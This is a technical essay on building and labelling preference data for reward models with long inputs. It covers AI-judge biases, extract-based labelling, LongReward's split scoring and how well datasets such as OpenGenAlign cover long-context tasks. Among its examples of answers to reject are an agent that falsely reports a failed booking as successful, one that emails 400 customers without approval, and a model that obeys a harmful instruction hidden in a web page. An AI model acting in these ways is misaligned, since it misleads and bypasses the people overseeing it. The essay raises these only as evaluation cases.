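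It would be easy to measure how far authorship predicts the labels. The Bradley-Terry model works for pairs of authors as well as for pairs of answers. Give each of the twelve models a single strength s, and set

P(model i beats model j) = σ(s_i − s_j)

A baseline can fit the twelve strengths to the training pairs, then use them to predict the test labels from only the names of the models that wrote the answers. The further a reward model exceeds this baseline, the stronger the evidence that it judges the answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues plot how often o3 preferred each model, but they don't report this baseline.

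Knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't help a reward model rank answers in best-of-N or PPO, because they all come from one policy model. These answers are similar in style and general quality, so the reward model has to tell them apart by smaller differences. The policy models that Zhang and colleagues trained did improve, so their reward model evidently learned more than which model wrote each answer. Adding pairs in which one model wrote both answers would directly train the reward model to detect these smaller differences, although o3's labels on such close pairs would probably be noisier.

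Random pairing also puts summaries of different lengths together. The XSum instruction doesn't specify a length, so one model may write a sentence and another three paragraphs. The longer summary will usually cover more of the article and have more room for invented details. Length is therefore associated with completeness in some pairs and with hallucination in others, and which affects the labels more depends on the models in the pool. Several of these models, such as Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, date from 2023 or earlier. Current models presumably hallucinate less, so the balance could be different in new pairs.

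### Biases of the judge

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that AI judges can agree well with people overall and still favour some answers for bad reasons. The best-known biases are towards answers in a particular position, longer answers, and answers written by the judge itself or a related model. These biases affect a preference dataset in quite different ways.

Position bias is the least worrying. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, puts the effect at up to 10 or 15 percentage points. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 15%, but it describes its figures as reported or expected and did not measure them. Neither estimate is specific to o3. If o3 took the first answer in 10% of pairs regardless of quality, half of those labels would be right by chance, leaving about 1,650 wrong ones in the training set. But a reward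 model that scores each answer separately isn't shown which came first, so as long as the order was random, the wrong labels are noise that favours no particular kind of answer.

The standard remedy is to judge each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and to treat a changed verdict as a tie. Zhang and colleagues don't mention this step. It would take two verdicts per pair instead of three and catch errors that repeated votes in the same order cannot. Developers could then drop the tied pairs or keep them, as Nakano and colleagues did.

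A preference for length is more harmful because length is a property of the answer itself. If o3 overrates long summaries, a reward model can learn to overrate them too, and PPO will then train the policy model to write more. Swapping the order of the answers does not correct this. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text by giving them an answer and a wordier version with the same meaning. The judges were more vulnerable to the extra words than to a change of order, and some strongly favoured the wordier version.

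OpenGenAlign's prompts already include the usual countermeasure to a judge's preference for longer answers, an instruction to value concision. This instruction would need to be tested on o3 itself, because *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for length varies between model families and that a remedy tuned on one provider's models may fail on another's. Counting how often the chosen answer is longer would be misleading, because the fuller answer is often the better one.

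Comparing o3's choices with the human verdicts is a better check for length bias. If o3 favoured longer answers no more than the annotators did, it should have picked the longer answer in about 29 of the 58 pairs where the two disagreed. A count of 38 or more would be hard to attribute to chance. A smaller excess could easily go undetected in so few pairs, so it would also make sense to repeat the *MM-JudgeBias* test by padding some of the summaries with repetition and having o3 compare them with the originals.

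Family preference is the hardest to assess. None of the answers in OpenGenAlign come from o3, but some come from other OpenAI models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies the same situation, in which judges score answers from related models but never their own. It reviews several earlier studies that found that judges prefer models from their own family, and one that found that judges favour models that behave like them, regardless of which company made those models.

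At least two of the twelve models in the pool are OpenAI's, so at least 20 of the 66 pairings compare an OpenAI model with another developer's. These pairings account for about 10,000 training pairs. If family preference reversed the verdict in one of every ten, about 1,000 labels would be wrong. That is fewer than in the position bias example, but the wrong labels would all favour the same style of writing, and a reward model could learn to prefer it.

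A high win rate for OpenAI's models does not prove that o3 is biased, because the GPT-4 models were probably among the best in the pool and o3 often had good reason to prefer them. The comparison has to hold quality constant, for example by checking whether o3 favours these models more than the annotators do on the same pairs. *Who Judges Matters* also records the probability the judge assigns to each answer's wording. Earlier work linked self-preference to the judge's familiarity with the wording, and this measurement shows how much of the judge's preference for its own model family remains after accounting for that familiarity.

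*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends a judge from a different family than the models under evaluation. The pool already includes models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba (Qwen), InternLM and Mistral, so a judge from Anthropic or Google would qualify. Replacing two of o3's three votes with one from each of those companies' models would keep the number of verdicts the same and reduce the influence of any one family's preferences. It would not remove a bias that all three judges share, such as the tendency, reported in the same paper, to reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. That bias could matter here because Summary B states the cause of the fire without hesitation.

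These checks require a judge to reread the source for every extra verdict, which takes little work for a restaurant record or a news article but a great deal for a 100,000-token file.

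## Making and labelling pairs when the input is too long to judge directly

Even if a developer can afford to have an AI judge read a 100,000-token file, the judge may miss the decisive passage, and the label may then be wrong. Several teams have therefore looked for ways to label a pair without asking for a direct verdict on the full input. They show the judge an extract, split the judgement into smaller ones, replace the document with a reference answer, or fix the label in advance by generating one answer that is meant to be worse.

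### How well AI judges read long inputs

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people check 3,158 claims from model-written summaries of 26 books. The books averaged 121,000 tokens and came out in 2023 or 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. To avoid paying for the reading, the researchers hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. Checking five summaries of one book still took about 11 hours, for which an annotator earned $200. Five summaries make ten pairs, so labels of this kind would cost about $20 a pair.

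The researchers then gave AI judges 723 of the claims, of which people had marked 654 as faithful and 69 as unfaithful. With so few unfaithful claims, plain accuracy would mean little, so they reported F1 scores. If P is the share of the judge's accusations that are correct and R is the share of unfaithful claims that it catches, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A judge that called every claim unfaithful would score 0.17 on the unfaithful claims. The corresponding score for faithful claims works the same way.

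| Judge and evidence | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quotations chosen by annotators | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five passages found by keyword search | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.955 | 0.582 |

Claude 3 Opus does about as well as a judge that catches 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flags 29 faithful ones. That is not accurate enough for preference labels, because two mostly accurate summaries differ in just these few claims. In the full dataset, annotators could refute only 37% of the unfaithful claims with something the book states directly, and half required indirect reasoning.

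Those judges date from early 2024, and current ones are better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on pairs from Long-RewardBench. On the 216 pairs that fitted within 65,536 tokens, GPT-5.6 chose the labelled answer about 82% of the time, Anthropic's Opus 72% and its smaller Haiku 71%. Kev-4B, a small model built for quick decisions, scored 62.5%. Even the best judge disagreed with almost one label in five, although some of those labels are probably wrong, for reasons given below. The pairs that were too long to include came mostly from the 64K group, so the longest inputs were largely untested.

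*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that every judge it compared did worse as the character count rose, and that weaker judges had particular trouble recognising content the source did not support. Part of that analysis concerns long answers, which are a separate problem from long inputs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) studies that problem with answers averaging over 9,000 tokens.

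### Labelling an extract

*To Jev or Not to Jev* suggests finding the relevant passages before a small model judges a long input. *LongRM* had already built training data in a similar way, with a method called short-to-long synthesis:

1. Weaker models answer a question from a long input that contains both the relevant passages and distracting text. The team varies the sampling and disturbs the input to get answers of different quality.
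2. The team picks out the critical passages and sets the rest aside.
3. A stronger model reads the critical passages, the question, the gold answer (the source dataset's own correct answer) and the weaker model's answer. It writes an assessment and gives scores for qualities such as helpfulness, faithfulness and completeness.
4. The team puts the discarded text back, up to a length of 128,000 tokens, and keeps the assessment and scores unchanged.

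The reward model then trains on the restored input. It must use the whole file to predict the verdict that a stronger model gave from a short extract with the answer available.

The largest group of examples in this first training stage is 5,000 questions from LongMIT, a dataset whose questions require several passages to answer. The stage also includes 2,000 summaries, 3,000 chat examples, 1,000 safety examples and 500 code examples. For safety and code, the team hides a short example with a known label inside a long neutral text or an unrelated codebase.

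Grading is far easier when the grader can see the gold answer. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) scored results on 15 long-input datasets using AI judges that saw the correct answer. The small judge Qwen-3.5-4B and the frontier judge Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 98.5% of verdicts. This check didn't compare them with people, so the two could share mistakes, but matching an answer to a known solution evidently doesn't require a large model. Because this method needs a known solution, it helps least with the open-ended tasks that most need a reward model.

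For summaries, *LongRM* instead puts tags around one passage of a long text, has a model summarise only that passage, and trains the reward model to judge the summary against the tagged passage and ignore everything else. Restoring the surrounding text therefore can't make the summary incomplete. But the tags show the reward model where the evidence is, so the training doesn't cover searching for it or judging a summary of a whole document.

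### When the rest of the document changes the verdict

Short-to-long synthesis rests on the assumption that the right verdict on the extract is also the right verdict on the full input. For a question q, an extract e, the remaining text r and two answers y₁ and y₂, this means

V(q, e, y₁, y₂) = V(q, e + r, y₁, y₂)

where V is the verdict that a perfect judge would give.

*SoLoPO* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a method for training policy models on long inputs, formalises the same idea. Its redundancy hypothesis is that, for any given task, a long text divides into a part that matters and a part the reader can ignore. The compression rate ρ is the proportion of the information that matters. This rate is below 100% for most question answering but exactly 100% for translation, where every sentence of the source has to be translated, so no extract can replace the full text.

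| Case | What the extract contains | Right verdict on the extract | Right verdict on the full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large file, fact stated once | The sentence with the fact | The answer that matches it | The same |
| Contract with a later amendment | Clause 4 without the amendment | 60 days | 90 days |
| Large file, one answer adds a detail | The sentence that settles the question | The answer without the detail | Depends on whether the rest of the file supports the detail |
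| Summary of the whole file | The passages that seem most important | The summary that covers those passages | Possibly the other one, if it covers more of the rest |

The assumption holds when the file states a fact once and the answers contain only that fact. In the contract, it fails only if the extract lacks the amendment. But somebody has to read the rest of the contract to know that the amendment exists, and the extract was meant to avoid that reading. This is less of a problem for synthetic questions, because the author writes the question from known passages.

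Added details are harder to judge, because a judge that sees only an extract can't tell an invented detail from a true one stated 50 pages away. *LongRM* instructs its grader to rely only on the clues provided, so a true detail from elsewhere in the document may count against an answer.

The *FABLES* results suggest that this happens often. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.675 on faithful claims when given quotations chosen by people who had read the book, against 0.932 when given the whole book. The evidence for a claim averaged only about 195 tokens, and some claims had no compact evidence. For a claim about a book that covers a private investigator's many cases, one annotator remarked, "I could recite the entire book." Five retrieved passages of up to 256 tokens worked better than the quotations on faithful claims, so it seems wise to keep some surrounding text in the extract. A better judge would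 make fewer mistakes with the whole book but could not recover what an extract leaves out.

Summaries of whole documents are closest to translation, because a judge needs all of the text to know what a summary has omitted, even though the summary uses only part of it.

An imperfect assumption may still give better labels than a direct reading. Let j be the judge's error rate on extracts and m the share of pairs whose right verdict changes when the rest of the text returns. If the two are independent, the share of wrong labels is

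j(1 − m) + m(1 − j)

because an error by the judge and a change in the right verdict cancel out when there are only two answers. With j at 10% and m at 5%, 14% of the labels are wrong. Suppose a direct reading gets 18% wrong, which is how often GPT-5.6 disagreed with the Long-RewardBench labels. Extracts are then the better choice as long as m stays below 10%. As judges get better at long inputs, the error rate of direct reading will fall, while m depends on the document and the extract. Labelling from extracts therefore has the most lasting value for questions where m is close to zero, such as lookups.

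The choice of filler also affects m. *LongRM* restores discarded text from the same document, and that text can contradict the verdict. Sun and colleagues instead add random unrelated documents, which lengthen their inputs from an average of 1,100 tokens to 7,500. Unrelated documents will rarely change the right verdict, but they are easier to ignore than text from the same document.

Correct labels on long inputs may not be the most efficient way to teach the search. Sun and colleagues train on the preference pair with the short input and add a penalty when the chosen answer's score changes with the long one:

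loss = preference loss on the extract + α × |score with extract − score with full input|

The penalty directly trains the model to give the same score with or without the irrelevant text, and α sets the penalty's weight. Simply moving the pairs to the long inputs, as short-to-long synthesis does, also worked, but less well. On a test of finding and using information in long texts, moving the pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 20.6 points, and the method with the penalty raised it by 22.4. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 10.7 and 16.0. These were policy models answering questions with known answers, so the size of the difference may not carry over to reward models for open-ended answers.

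### Scoring each answer separately

For its second stage of training, *LongRM* has several strong models score the two answers separately instead of comparing them side by side. Each model gives each answer a score from 0 to 10 with an explanation. The majority decides which answer is better, and *LongRM* discards pairs with no clear consensus.

Generative reward models then train on pairs of judgements instead of pairs of answers. A judgement that fits the consensus is chosen, and two that don't are rejected. The team wanted to stop explanations from contradicting verdicts, as they sometimes did in existing models. Reward models that output a number train on the answers themselves, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In both cases, about 80,000 of the roughly 86,000 examples in this stage are unrelated to long inputs. They come from two existing preference datasets, which the team added to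 preserve performance on short prompts.

Separate scoring eliminates position bias because the judge never sees the two answers together. But it also prevents the judge from using one answer to notice what the other left out. In the Harrowby pair, summary B mentions the planned reopening, which would alert a judge comparing the two that summary A omits it. A judge scoring summary A alone has to notice the omission by checking the summary against the article.

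Discarding unclear cases can make the labels much more accurate. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently. All three will agree on 52% of pairs. Keeping only those pairs would discard nearly half the data, but only about 1.5% of the remaining labels would be wrong, compared with about 10% if every pair were kept and labelled by majority vote.

Real judges would gain less because their mistakes overlap. If none of the three finds the contract's amendment, all three will choose 60 days. The method in *Who Judges the Judge?* predicts which judges will be reliable on each item and picks the jury accordingly. Any rule that requires agreement will also tend to remove the closest pairs, but a reward model used for best-of-N mostly has to separate close answers.

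### Splitting the judgement into four

*LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from OpenGenAlign's, also scores each answer separately, but it uses one judge, GLM-4, and changes the judge's input for each part of the judgement. GLM-4 gives four scores from 0 to 10, and their average is the reward.

The judge gives two of the scores, helpfulness and logicality, from the question and answer without the document. For helpfulness, it decides whether the answer meets the request, and for logicality, it looks for contradictions and faulty calculations.

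For faithfulness, the judge splits the answer into factual statements and skips sentences that only announce or sum up. A search system then finds the five passages of 128 tokens that best match each statement. The judge gives a statement 1 if the passages fully support it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. With n statements and a mark a for each, the score is

faithfulness = 10 × (sum of a) / n

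An answer with six supported statements, one partly supported and one invented scores 10 × 6.5 / 8, or 8.1.

Judging completeness requires the whole document. The judge reads it in sections of 4,096 tokens, notes whatever bears on the question, and then compares the answer with the combined notes. The judge would probably catch the contract's amendment this way, because the notes on clause 4 and on the amendment would be side by side. It could still miss a passage whose relevance only becomes clear from another section, as the summariser of *Pride and Prejudice* missed the dance.

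The researchers checked the scores against their own preferences on 464 pairs of answers from one policy model. The four scores together picked the preferred answer 66.2% of the time. GLM-4 picked it 57.1% of the time when it read the full document and compared the answers directly. A short-context reward model that saw only the question and the answers picked it 58.3% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so GLM-4 had no measurable advantage over the reward model despite reading the document.

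Leaving out helpfulness lowered the score from 66.2% to 63.1%, and leaving out logicality lowered it to 62.3%. Without either faithfulness or completeness, it dropped to 57.8%, the same as the model that never saw the document. The procedures that consult the source therefore account for most of the gain. The 66.2% still looks low compared with o3's 81% on OpenGenAlign, but GLM-4 is an older judge, and two answers from the same model are usually harder to tell apart.

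The team then built preference pairs for DPO by having a policy model write ten answers to each prompt and pairing the answers with the highest and lowest rewards. The documents ranged from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, average score | GLM-4-9B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| DPO, pairs labelled without the document | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| DPO, pairs labelled by *LongReward* | 59.9 | 62.1 |

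Labels from a reward model that never saw the document produced a quarter of the gain for Llama and 60% of it for GLM-4-9B. Much of what improves an answer about a long document can therefore be learned without reading it. On questions about a single document, however, these labels slightly lowered the scores, from 66.1 to 65.0 for Llama and from 68.4 to 67.5 for GLM-4-9B, while the *LongReward* labels raised them to 67.8 and 71.9.

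Because the faithfulness formula rewards the proportion of supported statements, an answer can score higher without removing any unsupported ones. If the answer above gained eight more supported statements, its score would rise to 9.1 with the invention still in place. Something like this seems to have happened in training. Llama's answers went from 21.8 facts on average to 32.9, and the supported share rose from 91.9% to 92.9%, so unsupported facts rose from roughly 1.8 to 2.3 per answer. For GLM-4-9B, they rose from about 1.6 to 1.8. Whether these answers are more faithful depends on whether a reader cares about the error rate or the number of errors. A developer who cares about the number could instead subtract a fixed amount for each unsupported statement.

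Zhang, Hou and colleagues estimate that the method also takes tens of model calls for each answer. At 20 calls per answer, ten answers to each of 10,000 prompts would take two million calls.

### Replacing the document with a reference answer

*S2L-RM*, a short workshop paper, describes an approach that needs much less computation. A factual checker compares each answer with a reference answer and keeps only those that are close enough to it. Any short-context reward model can then score the remaining answers from the question, the reference and the answer. Neither step requires the document. The *LongReward* experiment also included labels made without the document, but there the reward model had no reference and nothing filtered out false answers.

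The reference answer is in effect a very short extract, with the same weakness. The checker cannot confirm a true and useful detail that the reference lacks. The approach should work well for questions with one definite answer. It is riskier for summaries, where Stiennon and colleagues found that people often prefer a model's version to the reference. An excellent summary could fail the check because it selects different facts, while a duller one that follows the reference would pass. The paper reports accurate labels but calls its experiments preliminary.

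### Making one answer worse on purpose

A developer can avoid much of the judging by deliberately producing the worse answer. Long-RewardBench does this mainly by damaging the input. It takes questions, documents and gold answers from existing long-input datasets such as LongBench, L-Eval and InfiniteBench, and uses various models to write answers. An automatic metric for each task scores every answer against the gold answer, and these scores determine the ranking. Strong models then write explanations for the ranking.

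The benchmark has 1,000 pairs and 900 rankings of two to four answers. The number of rankings is the sum of the paper's task totals minus the number of pairs.

| Task | Pairs | Rankings | How the team weakens answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 240 | 282 | Removes documents that contain the clues, or lengthens the input |
| Summarisation | 200 | 229 | Truncates the source |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 160 | 2 | Removes some of the examples |
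| Safety | 140 | 0 | Generates some answers under misaligned conditions |
| Citation | 100 | 290 | Inserts irrelevant or false citations |
| Code | 100 | 97 | No method specific to code |
| Mathematics | 60 | 0 | Corrupts intermediate steps or reveals part of the solution |

The paper says in one passage that the benchmark has 2,200 items, but the table of tasks and the counts of pairs and rankings both add up to 1,900. All rankings for a given prompt come from the same sequence of four answers, so the 900 rankings may cover as few as 300 prompts.

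In half of the pairs, the same model wrote both answers, but the team damaged its input for one of them, for instance by adding 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of distracting text or cutting 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of source. This is a strength because a reward model can't do well on these pairs by recognising which model wrote each answer, as it might with OpenGenAlign's random pairings.

The other option is to damage the answer directly. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) have a model write one answer, choose a label ("more preferred" or "less preferred"), and then have the model write a second answer to fit the label. The instructions name qualities to change, such as accuracy or coverage. If the model is given a correct summary of the Harrowby fire and asked for a less accurate one, it might add that an electrical fault started the fire. The two summaries would then differ only in the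 invented cause, which is the kind of pair OpenGenAlign lacks.

Shen and colleagues analyse the trade-off with a weight. Training on their synthetic pairs is equivalent to training on natural pairs in which each second answer counts in proportion to

weight = P(second answer when written to order) / P(second answer when written naturally)

If every weight were 1, the synthetic pairs would be a perfect substitute. An error that models often make but would seldom produce on request gets a weight near 0, so the reward model hardly learns about it. AI-judged pairs have natural answers but some wrong labels. A wrong label gets a very large weight, because correctly labelled data would almost never contain it. Shen and colleagues conclude that writing answers to order is better when it changes the answers less than it improves the labels. They report better reward models on three datasets: general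 prompts, summaries of Reddit posts, and questions with Wikipedia passages. None of these tests the method on very long inputs.

With long inputs, improving an answer by this method would be much harder than making it worse. A model can make an answer worse without looking at the source, but to improve it, the model has to find what the first answer missed, which is the original problem again. A developer might therefore ask only for worse answers, but then every rejected answer would be an edited one, and a reward model could learn to detect the editing. Making harmless edits to the chosen answer too would address this, as Huang and colleagues did in their experiment with planted errors.

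### Word overlap as the label

A damaged input doesn't guarantee a worse answer, so Long-RewardBench relies on its metrics to confirm the order. For summaries the metric is ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that the summary and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has L words, the reference a words and the summary b words, the usual balanced form of the score is

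ROUGE-L = 2L / (a + b)

For example, the reference "A fire destroyed the roof of the Harrowby baths on Tuesday night" has 12 words. The summary "Harrowby swimming pool lost its roof in a blaze on Tuesday night" is fluent and correct, but the longest series of words it shares with the reference in the same order is only four ("roof on Tuesday night"), so it scores 8 / 24, or 0.33. Another summary copies the reference but changes Tuesday to Monday. It shares 11 words and scores 0.92, even though it is false.

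In its rankings, the team places an answer first if it scores more than 90% of the gold score, and third if it scores 25% to 50%. If the gold score is 1, which is the reference's score against itself, the false summary comes first and the correct one comes third, in a category the team describes as significantly flawed. Requiring a wide gap between scores doesn't prevent this, because the metric scores the false summary far above the correct one. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE can be no better than chance at predicting human preferences, which suggests that the example is plausible.

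The label is more reliable when the low-scoring summary also came from a truncated source, because the truncation and the metric then both suggest that it is the worse summary. It is least reliable when both models saw the full text and differed only in wording. This makes GPT-5.6's 82% agreement with the labels harder to interpret. The judge disagreed with the labels on about 39 of the 216 pairs, and it may have been right in some of them. Having people read the sources for those 39 pairs would be affordable and would show how many of the disagreements are the judge's errors.

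### Real errors and manufactured ones

Deliberately inserted errors give cleaner labels, but a reward model will eventually have to judge unplanned ones too. The *FABLES* annotations record errors of this kind. The largest group of unfaithful claims, 39%, misstated the condition of a character or relationship, and 32% misreported events. Annotators also faulted between 52% and 85% of the summaries, depending on the model that wrote them, for leaving out important information.

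Truncating a document also causes omissions, but unusual ones. If the summariser never receives the last half of a report, its summary will contain nothing from that half, and a reward model can detect this by checking whether the ending appears at all. A summary of the full report, by contrast, may cover the beginning, middle and end and still leave out the one event that explains the others. Kim and colleagues found that models with long inputs tended to overemphasise the endings of books, so cutting material from the beginning might imitate a real fault better than cutting it from the end.

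A model given a damaged input still tries to answer well, so its mistakes are presumably closer to natural ones than those it makes on request. But if the document lacks the relevant passage, the model may say that the document doesn't contain the answer. Sun and colleagues mention "No answer" as a typical rejected response in their data. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to penalise any statement that information is missing, including true ones.

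A developer can use this problem to make preference pairs by keeping both versions of the input. If the developer removes the amendment from the contract, a model will correctly answer that the notice period is 60 days. Given the full contract, a good model will answer 90. The chosen answer is therefore 90 for the full contract and 60 for the shortened one. As in Pitis and colleagues' dataset, the same two answers appear with opposite labels, but here the document is real and each answer came from a model's attempt to answer the question correctly.

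Manufactured pairs like these are suitable for training, but natural errors are worth the extra cost for testing. The *FABLES* annotations could supply a small test set. Ranking each book's summaries by their share of unfaithful claims would give about 250 pairs based on human annotations, with inputs averaging 121,000 tokens. Copyright prevents the researchers from distributing the books, so anyone running the test would have to buy 26 novels.

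## Whether the three tasks cover long-context judgements

A reward model can learn only the kinds of judgement that occur in its preference pairs, however accurate the labels are. Every pair in OpenGenAlign comes from one of three tasks: answering a question from web passages, describing a business from its record, or summarising a news article. Zhang and colleagues offer the dataset for training and testing reward models for open-ended long-context generation in general, so the three tasks serve as proxies for a much wider set.

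The case for using them this way comes down to a short argument:

1. The three datasets represent the common uses of long inputs.
2. Other uses call for the same judgements as these do.
3. A reward model trained on the three will therefore judge answers well in the other uses too.

Zhang and colleagues assert in one sentence that the datasets cover a broad range of circumstances, but don't spell out this argument. The argument depends mostly on the claim that different uses of long inputs call for the same judgements. If they all did, a reward model could learn those judgements from restaurant records alone, and it would hardly matter how often people ask for descriptions of restaurants.

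### Where the three tasks came from

The three tasks come from *RAGTruth*, a corpus of hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation that Niu and colleagues built in 2024. They call question answering, data-to-text and news summarisation widely recognised tasks and give no other reason for choosing them.

Annotators marked by hand the exact words in each answer that the source did not support. Two annotators worked on every answer, and it went to a third review if they differed considerably. To keep this work manageable, Niu and colleagues used only questions about daily life, limited the number of web passages and trimmed the Yelp records. These decisions were sensible for a study of hallucination, but they favoured short and simple inputs.

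A year later, *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) kept the three task types and the Yelp data but replaced the other sources. The description of the dataset later changed, but the sources stayed the same.

| Dataset | Described as | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Retrieval-augmented generation | MS MARCO | Yelp | CNN/Daily Mail, recent news |
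| RAG-Reward | Retrieval-augmented generation | WebGLM | Yelp | XSum |
| OpenGenAlign | Open-ended long-context generation | WebGLM | Yelp | XSum |

The "broad range of circumstances" claim was originally about retrieval. In the earlier version, Zhang and colleagues concluded that a reward model trained on the three datasets would significantly improve the development and evaluation of retrieval systems. In the later version, they made nearly the same claim about long-context understanding.

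The term "open-ended" has also changed meaning. Niu and colleagues contrasted their three tasks with open-ended generation, in which a model writes without source material, while Zhang and colleagues use the same three task types as examples of open-ended generation. Both usages are defensible, since the term can mean either that an answer has no source or that it has no single correct wording. But a reader who takes it in the older sense will expect a very different dataset.

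The three tasks came from a study of hallucination, not from a survey of what people do with long inputs, so the claim of breadth needs other support. The datasets may still be suitable, since many datasets are useful for purposes their makers did not intend.

"Answers based on supplied material" would describe all three tasks better than "retrieval" or "long-context". A search system might well find the web passages in WebGLM, but the prompt includes the restaurant's record and the BBC article, so nobody has to search for them. The inputs are also too short for "long-context" to fit well.

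The original reason for using short sources also mostly no longer applies. Niu and colleagues had to pay annotators $25 an hour to read their sources, but o3 does nearly all of the reading in OpenGenAlign. Zhang and colleagues could have applied the same three task types to longer documents, such as annual reports or court judgments. They would have needed to check the labels at the new length, but would not have needed thousands of hours of human reading.

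### A wider list of judgements

Developers test policy models with long inputs on many other tasks, including finding planted facts, learning from many examples in the prompt, re-ranking search results and writing with citations. Long-RewardBench has seven task types, including code, mathematics and safety. Comparing the three tasks with these lists slightly overstates the gap in coverage, because some of the listed tasks don't need a reward model. A program can check whether a model found a planted fact or put search results in the right order.

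It is fairer to compare the three tasks with the judgements a reward model for long inputs might have to make. Each row below gives an example answer that the reward model should reject.

| Judgement | An answer to reject | In the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Local fact | Gives the wrong closing time for a restaurant | Covered by all three |
| Whole-document completeness | Summarises a report without its main finding | Covered by data-to-text and summarisation, for short inputs |
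| Contradiction between documents | Presents one witness's account as settled when another's differs | Partly covered by question answering |
| Later update | Gives the notice period from before the amendment | Absent |
| Missing answer | Supplies a price that the file never states | Partly covered by question answering and data-to-text |
| Early instruction still in force | Quotes dollars after the user asked for euros 50 pages earlier | Absent |
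| Code across files | Renames a function but misses a call to it in another file | Absent |
| Agent history | Reports a booking as successful when the log ends in an error | Absent |
| Long conversation | Suggests a satay recipe to a user who mentioned a peanut allergy last month | Absent |
| Safety | Obeys a harmful instruction hidden in a web page | Absent |

"Absent" means that the task isn't designed to require the judgement. A few news articles probably contain corrections to their own opening paragraphs, but a reward model will not learn much from so few.

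Six of the ten judgements are absent, but that count means little by itself. Anyone could make the three tasks look worse by adding five rows about code, or better by splitting "local fact" into names, dates and amounts. What matters is how often each judgement decides between two answers in the use that a developer has in mind. If judgement i decides a share pᵢ of the comparisons, and the reward model gets a share aᵢ of those right, then

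overall accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ

Suppose a reward model is right 85% of the time on comparisons decided by judgements it has learned, and half the time on the rest. In an assistant that mostly summarises documents, the learned judgements might decide 90% of comparisons, and overall accuracy would be 81.5%. In a coding assistant they might decide only 20%, and accuracy would be 57%. Training data that is quite good for the first developer would therefore be nearly useless for the second.

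A reward model can do worse than guess on a judgement it hasn't learned, because it can be systematically wrong. In the contract with the amended notice period, the wrong answer quotes clause 4 word for word, and a reward model that has learned to score quotations from the source highly will prefer it. If accuracy on the unlearned judgements were 25% instead of 50%, the coding assistant's reward model would be right only 37% of the time, and reversing all its verdicts would make it more accurate.

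### Faithfulness and completeness elsewhere

One could accept every row of the table and still defend the three tasks, on the grounds that most rows are cases of faithfulness or completeness in unfamiliar settings. The false report of a booking is unfaithful to the log, and the missed function call is an incomplete edit. The satay recipe doesn't account for something the user said, much as a poor summary leaves out something in the article. On this view, a reward model that has learned to check whether the source supports an answer, and whether the answer leaves anything out, can apply those checks in almost any setting.

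This reply has considerable merit, and the variety of the three tasks supports it. *RAGTruth* shows that the same criterion catches different faults in each task. Models hallucinated at least once in 69% of their descriptions of businesses, compared with 29% of their answers to questions and 30% of their news summaries. Many of the errors in the descriptions came from misreading the JSON, particularly times and attributes. Hallucinations per summary rose from 0.29 for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest, perhaps partly because longer articles get longer summaries. In the other two tasks, Niu and colleagues found almost no relation between hallucinations and input length. A reward model trained on all three tasks has to learn to detect misread fields as well as invented details.

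But the same data also suggest where the reply falls short. The criterion has the same name in each task, but the evidence for it differs, and a reward model has to learn what counts as evidence. In a restaurant's record, every field is equally current, so any field can support a claim. In an agent's log, a booking may fail twice and then go through. "The booking failed" then matches two entries word for word but is false, because only the last entry counts. A model trained on restaurant records has not had to learn that the order of entries matters.

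Outside knowledge causes a similar problem. Niu and colleagues labelled a statement as a hallucination if the source did not mention it, even if it might be true, for example that a restaurant takes credit cards. They reasoned that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date. OpenGenAlign is equally strict. This rule suits descriptions of restaurants, but an assistant that edits a codebase needs to know the programming language, which the codebase will not explain. A reward model that applied this rule to code could penalise the better answer for using a standard function that is not in the files.

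Niu and colleagues expected that others might want a looser rule, so they marked the possibly true statements separately. Anyone using their corpus can count these statements as acceptable. OpenGenAlign's labels can't be adjusted this way, because each one records only which answer was preferred.

An agent's actions also need to be judged, and neither criterion addresses them. Suppose an agent has to tell customers about a delay. It emails all 400 of them without asking anyone to check the text, then reports exactly what it did. The report is faithful and complete, but the agent should have asked before sending the emails. The three tasks consist entirely of writing, so nothing in them would prepare a reward model to make that judgement.

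Code is less worrying than its row in the table suggests, because running the program will often reveal the missed function call. A reward model still has to judge what tests don't catch, such as whether another programmer could follow the change.

### One order of priorities

o3's instructions put faithfulness ahead of completeness, but other uses of long inputs call for other orders. A lawyer who asks for every email that might mention a disputed payment would rather discard ten irrelevant ones than miss the one that matters. For her, completeness comes first. A model handling a web page with a harmful instruction in it should put safety ahead of both.

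A reward model trained on OpenGenAlign can't adjust for such differences, because only o3 receives the criteria. The reward model learns one fixed trade-off and will apply it to the lawyer's emails too.

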